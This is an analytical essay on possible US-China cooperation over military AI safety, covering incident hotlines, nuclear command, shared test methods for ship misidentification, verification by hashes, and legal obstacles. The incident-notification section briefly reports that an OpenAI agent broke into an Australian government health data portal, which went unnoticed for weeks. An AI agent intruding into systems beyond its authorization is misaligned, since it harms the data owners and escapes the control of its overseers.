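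Verification matters most when one side gives something up because it believes the other will do the same. For example, a country that stopped using AI in its warning system would be taking a risk if its rival secretly kept using it. Verification matters less when countries share technical methods, such as a better way to count test failures, because a country that learned the method would lose nothing if its rival didn't use it.

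The table ranks six candidates by how plausible progress is over the next few years. A ranking by importance would be very different.

| Rank | Candidate | Do both sides gain? | Can they avoid revealing capabilities? | Can they check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Civilian standards | Yes, through safer products and common methods | Yes, the work is already public | For many civilian products, but not for weapons |
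| 2 | Shared definitions | Yes, through fewer misunderstandings | Yes, with imaginary examples | The wording, but not how forces apply it |
| 3 | Incident notification | Yes, in a crisis | Partly, since a message reveals that something failed | Only partly, because silence may mean nothing happened |
| 4 | Test methods | Yes, through fewer accidents, though weapons also improve | Yes, with public data and models | No, but neither side has to rely on it |
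| 5 | Verification research | Yes, but mostly later | Yes, with civilian models | Making this possible is the purpose |
| 6 | Nuclear command systems | Yes, more than from any other subject | Only at the level of principle | No |

A 2025 paper by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considers whether joint research might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation.

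The paper is about AI safety in general. Military use changes where dialogue or shared standards are plausible, because a protocol that is harmless for a chatbot may help an enemy improve a missile. Verification research ranks lower here because it will take longer to produce something a military can use.

### Words and civilian standards

Jiang wants a shared definition of human control so that the two countries can't use identical language to justify different levels of autonomy. The Shenzhen agreement, as Bessent described it, carries that risk.

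Negotiators could start by having each team separately classify the same ten hypothetical weapons as under human control or not. One might be a loitering munition that its operator can recall, and another the same munition without a radio link. Comparing the answers would identify any cases where the teams disagreed despite using the same phrase. The exercise would reveal nothing about real weapons, though officials might avoid answers that cast doubt on a weapon their own side was developing.

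The United States and China have differed even over what to call AI. The White House said in September that both countries had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but Xinhua's announcement of the same agreement used "AI", and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said only that it respected the American wording. This difference did no harm, but a similar disagreement about what counts as an "incident" could leave one government waiting for a warning that the other saw no reason to send.

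Civilian standards bodies are a more established place for this work. China and the United States are both members of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint AI committee of the two main international standards organizations. The committee has produced documents on AI vocabulary, the robustness of neural networks and the controllability of automated systems (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024). Experts negotiate the text in working groups, and national members then vote on it.

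International technical standards can be used in Chinese weapons development without any military agreement. Under China's 1984 rules on military standards, drafters are to study foreign standards and adopt suitable ones. The Chinese Institute of Command and Control's reliability standard, T/CICC 35012-2025, cites only civilian and international documents. A sound international method for measuring robustness could therefore be included in a Chinese defense contract because an engineer found it useful.

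Such standards are too general to limit how often a missile may mistake a ferry for a warship, and most of them are voluntary. No foreign laboratory will get to test a missile against a standard and certify the result, as laboratories can with civilian products. American officials might also object if they came to see an ordinary technical committee as a step toward the global governance they reject.

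### Reporting an incident

Incident notification is the only candidate that both governments have formally agreed to pursue. A recent incident suggests how it might help. According to a September CNN report retold by CCTV, an American intelligence analyst's chatbot wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. American forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer looked more closely and found that AI had helped write the analyst's report.

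If the ship had been Chinese and the boarding had begun, the United States might have calmed the crisis by telling China that the intelligence was wrong and the boarding party was leaving. That message would have shown that American analysts use chatbots, which is already known, but would have revealed nothing about the sensors that had tracked the ship.

A channel is useless, however, if the owner of a system doesn't know that the system has misbehaved. CCTV also reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal in June 2026. OpenAI noticed in August and told Australia on 10 September, almost three months after the intrusion. If a U.S. military AI system similarly broke into a Chinese command network, Beijing might discover it long before Washington did.

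Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, doubts that existing military hotlines work. Chinese officials refused American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Freeman argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have decided how to respond, which may take days. That is far too slow if automated cyber defenses are retaliating against each other within minutes.

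The two sides could reduce the delay by agreeing on a few messages in advance, such as "we have received your report and are investigating". If Chinese leaders approved the wording in peacetime, a duty officer could send it at once without making a political decision. Freeman's criticism suggests even this would need explicit permission from top leaders.

The recipient also has to decide whether to believe the message, since an attacker could call a deliberate operation an accident to gain time. The claim would be more credible if the intrusion stopped within minutes of the message, or if the sender named other affected computers that the victim could check. An agreement could list such steps, though a careful attacker might take some of them too.

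The current arrangement also leaves unclear who would answer a warning. China and the United States have handled AI in their trade talks, and Treasury Secretary Bessent led the American work on the channel. In Beijing, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department has a formal responsibility for AI. In Washington, the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon share the subject. A warning about a drone would have to get from economic officials to the officers controlling nearby forces, which is a good reason to consider Jiang's separate military hotline.

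### Nuclear command

Cooperation would help most in nuclear command, where a mistake could kill millions of people in both countries. Nuclear command is also the hardest subject to discuss in detail, because an engineer who explained where AI helps assess warning data would be telling a rival where to attack or what to fake.

The 2024 pledge avoids this by staying general. Qi Haotian, another contributor to Xiao and colleagues, explains that it may not be enough because AI enters strategic decisions at many points, not only at the decision to launch. For example, one program might filter radar data, a second might estimate whether an attack is real and a third might rank the possible responses. A president who then chose the top option would have kept the pledge, even if all three programs had made the same mistake.

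Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic and wants both sides to consider AI's possible benefits. He suggests dividing nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps and identifying the risk at each one. The two countries could do this for a fictional nuclear-armed state and compare where they would allow AI to filter information, recommend an action or act alone. This comparison would be more precise than the pledge and would not expose a real network.

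Nobody could check the results, though, because software can change overnight and neither country is likely to let inspectors read the code in its warning centers. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute considers the 2024 principle an important point of agreement but sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear-related systems. No one can tell from the pledge how far that integration has gone.

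### How to exchange a test method

Target recognition looks like an unlikely subject for cooperation, since it helps weapons find things to destroy. But one of its errors, mistaking a civilian ship for a warship, can hurt both sides and start a crisis. The two countries could work on measuring that error without exchanging any military data or models:

1. They agree on the error to measure, which is the share of civilian ships that a model labels as warships.
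2. They choose public photographs of civilian ships and a public recognition model that neither military uses.
3. Each team tests the public model with its usual method, and they compare their reports.
4. They find out why the reports differ and write down a common method.
5. Each team takes the method home and applies it to its own secret systems. It tells the other side nothing about the results.

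Suppose the public collection has ten photographs of each of 300 ships, and software makes three more versions of every photograph by adding rain, dusk or fog. The model makes no mistakes in clear weather. The first team counts 3,000 photographs and concludes, with 90% confidence, that the clear-weather error rate is below 0.08%. The second team counts 300 ships, because photographs of the same ship are not independent, and gets a limit of 0.76%, about ten times higher. The teams learn that their methods can give very different answers for the same model.

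The teams then look at bad weather, and the model mistakes three ships for warships in rain, three at dusk and 18 in fog. The first team averages all four conditions and reports 24 errors in 1,200, or 2%. The second reports the worst condition, fog, with 18 errors in 300, or 6%. A commander who saw only the first figure might use the system in fog. A common method could require both figures, and require testers to count ships instead of pictures.

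Much of the material for technical dialogue or shared standards is already public. Engineers could begin by applying the Chinese reliability standard and the Pentagon's test guidebook to the same public model.

The questions each team asks could still reveal some information. If one team kept asking about infrared images of small boats at night, the other might guess what its military was building. The teams could reduce this risk by taking their list of test conditions from civilian weather and shipping records, and testing anything more specific at home. They should also keep final scores secret, because a military that disclosed a 6% error rate in fog would help its enemy decide when to move.

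Exchanging a test method requires less trust than promising to limit weapons. Each team would gain a better way to test its own weapons, even though neither could verify that the other had used the method on a real one.

### Research on verification

Verification researchers look for ways to prove something about an AI system without revealing the system. One simple tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. A developer could record the hash of the model that passed a test, and nobody could work out the model from the hash alone. If someone later changed even one of the model's parameters, its hash would almost certainly change.

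The fingerprint shows only that two files are the same, not that the test was any good or that the file is the one running inside a particular missile. To prove which file the missile is running, an inspector would need trusted hardware in the missile or some other access to it, and a military would worry that the inspector could learn much more.

Researchers can work on these problems with civilian models and ordinary computers, so the early stages are easy to share. Both governments have a reason to support this work. Sun names the difficulty of verification, along with distrust, as an obstacle to progress on AI and nuclear weapons. Joint research would also help both militaries accept verification devices, because an officer from either country is unlikely to trust a device that only the other country has examined.

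### Would it help an enemy?

The most serious objection to technical dialogue or shared standards is that safer AI is often better military AI. Chinese authors want trustworthy systems largely because they expect untrustworthy ones to fail in combat. Suppose a shared test method helped the PLA reduce the share of its anti-ship missiles that go after civilian ships from 4% to 1%. If it fired 500 missiles, 15 more would head for warships, which could be American.

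The United States has faced a similar choice before, over permissive action links, which prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. These devices make an accident or theft less dangerous for everyone, but the Clinton administration decided in the early 1990s not to share the technology with China, David Sanger and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* in 2007. Officials feared that it would reveal too much about American weapons.

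Supporters of cooperation reply that the two countries share the risk of accidents. If a Chinese system mistakes an American airliner for a bomber, Americans die first, and the two countries may then go to war. Each side is therefore safer if the other's warning and identification systems make fewer mistakes in peacetime.

Which argument is stronger depends partly on how likely war is for other reasons. Suppose a war would do 1,000 units of damage to a country. Sharing a method cuts the yearly chance of war through an AI error from 0.2% to 0.1%, which prevents one unit of damage a year on average. But it also improves the enemy's weapons, adding 5%, or 50 units, to the damage from any war. If the overall chance of war is 1% a year, the added damage averages half a unit a year and sharing is worthwhile. If it is 3%, the added damage averages one and a half units and sharing does more harm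 than good. Nobody knows the real figures, so reasonable officials could reach opposite conclusions.

The case for cooperation also depends on the subject. The two countries could work together on detecting false alarms, which mainly prevents unwanted wars, and leave out resistance to decoys and jamming, which mainly helps a weapon hit its target. They could not separate the two completely, because a model that gets better at recognizing ships in fog will be better at finding warships as well as at avoiding ferries.

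The objection is weakest for methods that are already public. Chinese engineers can read the American guidebooks, and Americans can read the Chinese standard. Discussing these documents would give each side some practical knowledge, such as which tests are worth the time, but far less than sharing a working system would.

### Secrecy, law and distrust

Even a sensible exchange might be hard to hold, because the people who know most about testing Chinese weapons work in organizations that rarely let them speak to foreigners. China's secrecy rules might limit a Chinese engineer to discussing American failures or invented examples. American testers of classified systems face similar limits.

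American law also restricts technical dialogue. Since 2000, a statute has barred the Pentagon from military contacts with the PLA that would create a security risk by exposing the PLA to certain advanced capabilities. Under US arms export rules, help with "testing" is a defense service, and US policy is to refuse licenses for such services to China. The National University of Defense Technology, whose professors helped write the Tsinghua glossary, has been on a US trade blacklist since 2015. Published research is much easier to share, but an American engineer would need to consult a lawyer before offering tailored advice to a Chinese weapons laboratory.

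Distrust affects even harmless subjects. China argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, and Xiao says American export controls and blacklists look to Beijing like an attempt to contain China's development. In Washington, Bessent defended the Shenzhen agreement while calling Chinese models "dangerous" and blaming them for cyberattacks. Chinese officials could see an American proposal for joint tests as a way to measure how far behind China is, while Americans could see a Chinese proposal as a way to acquire expertise that the chip restrictions can't block.

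Civilian laboratories therefore have the best chance of starting a technical dialogue. They can use public models, publish everything and let each military read the results. The method for counting misidentified ships would work equally well for a coast guard or a shipping company, so researchers could describe it without mentioning weapons.
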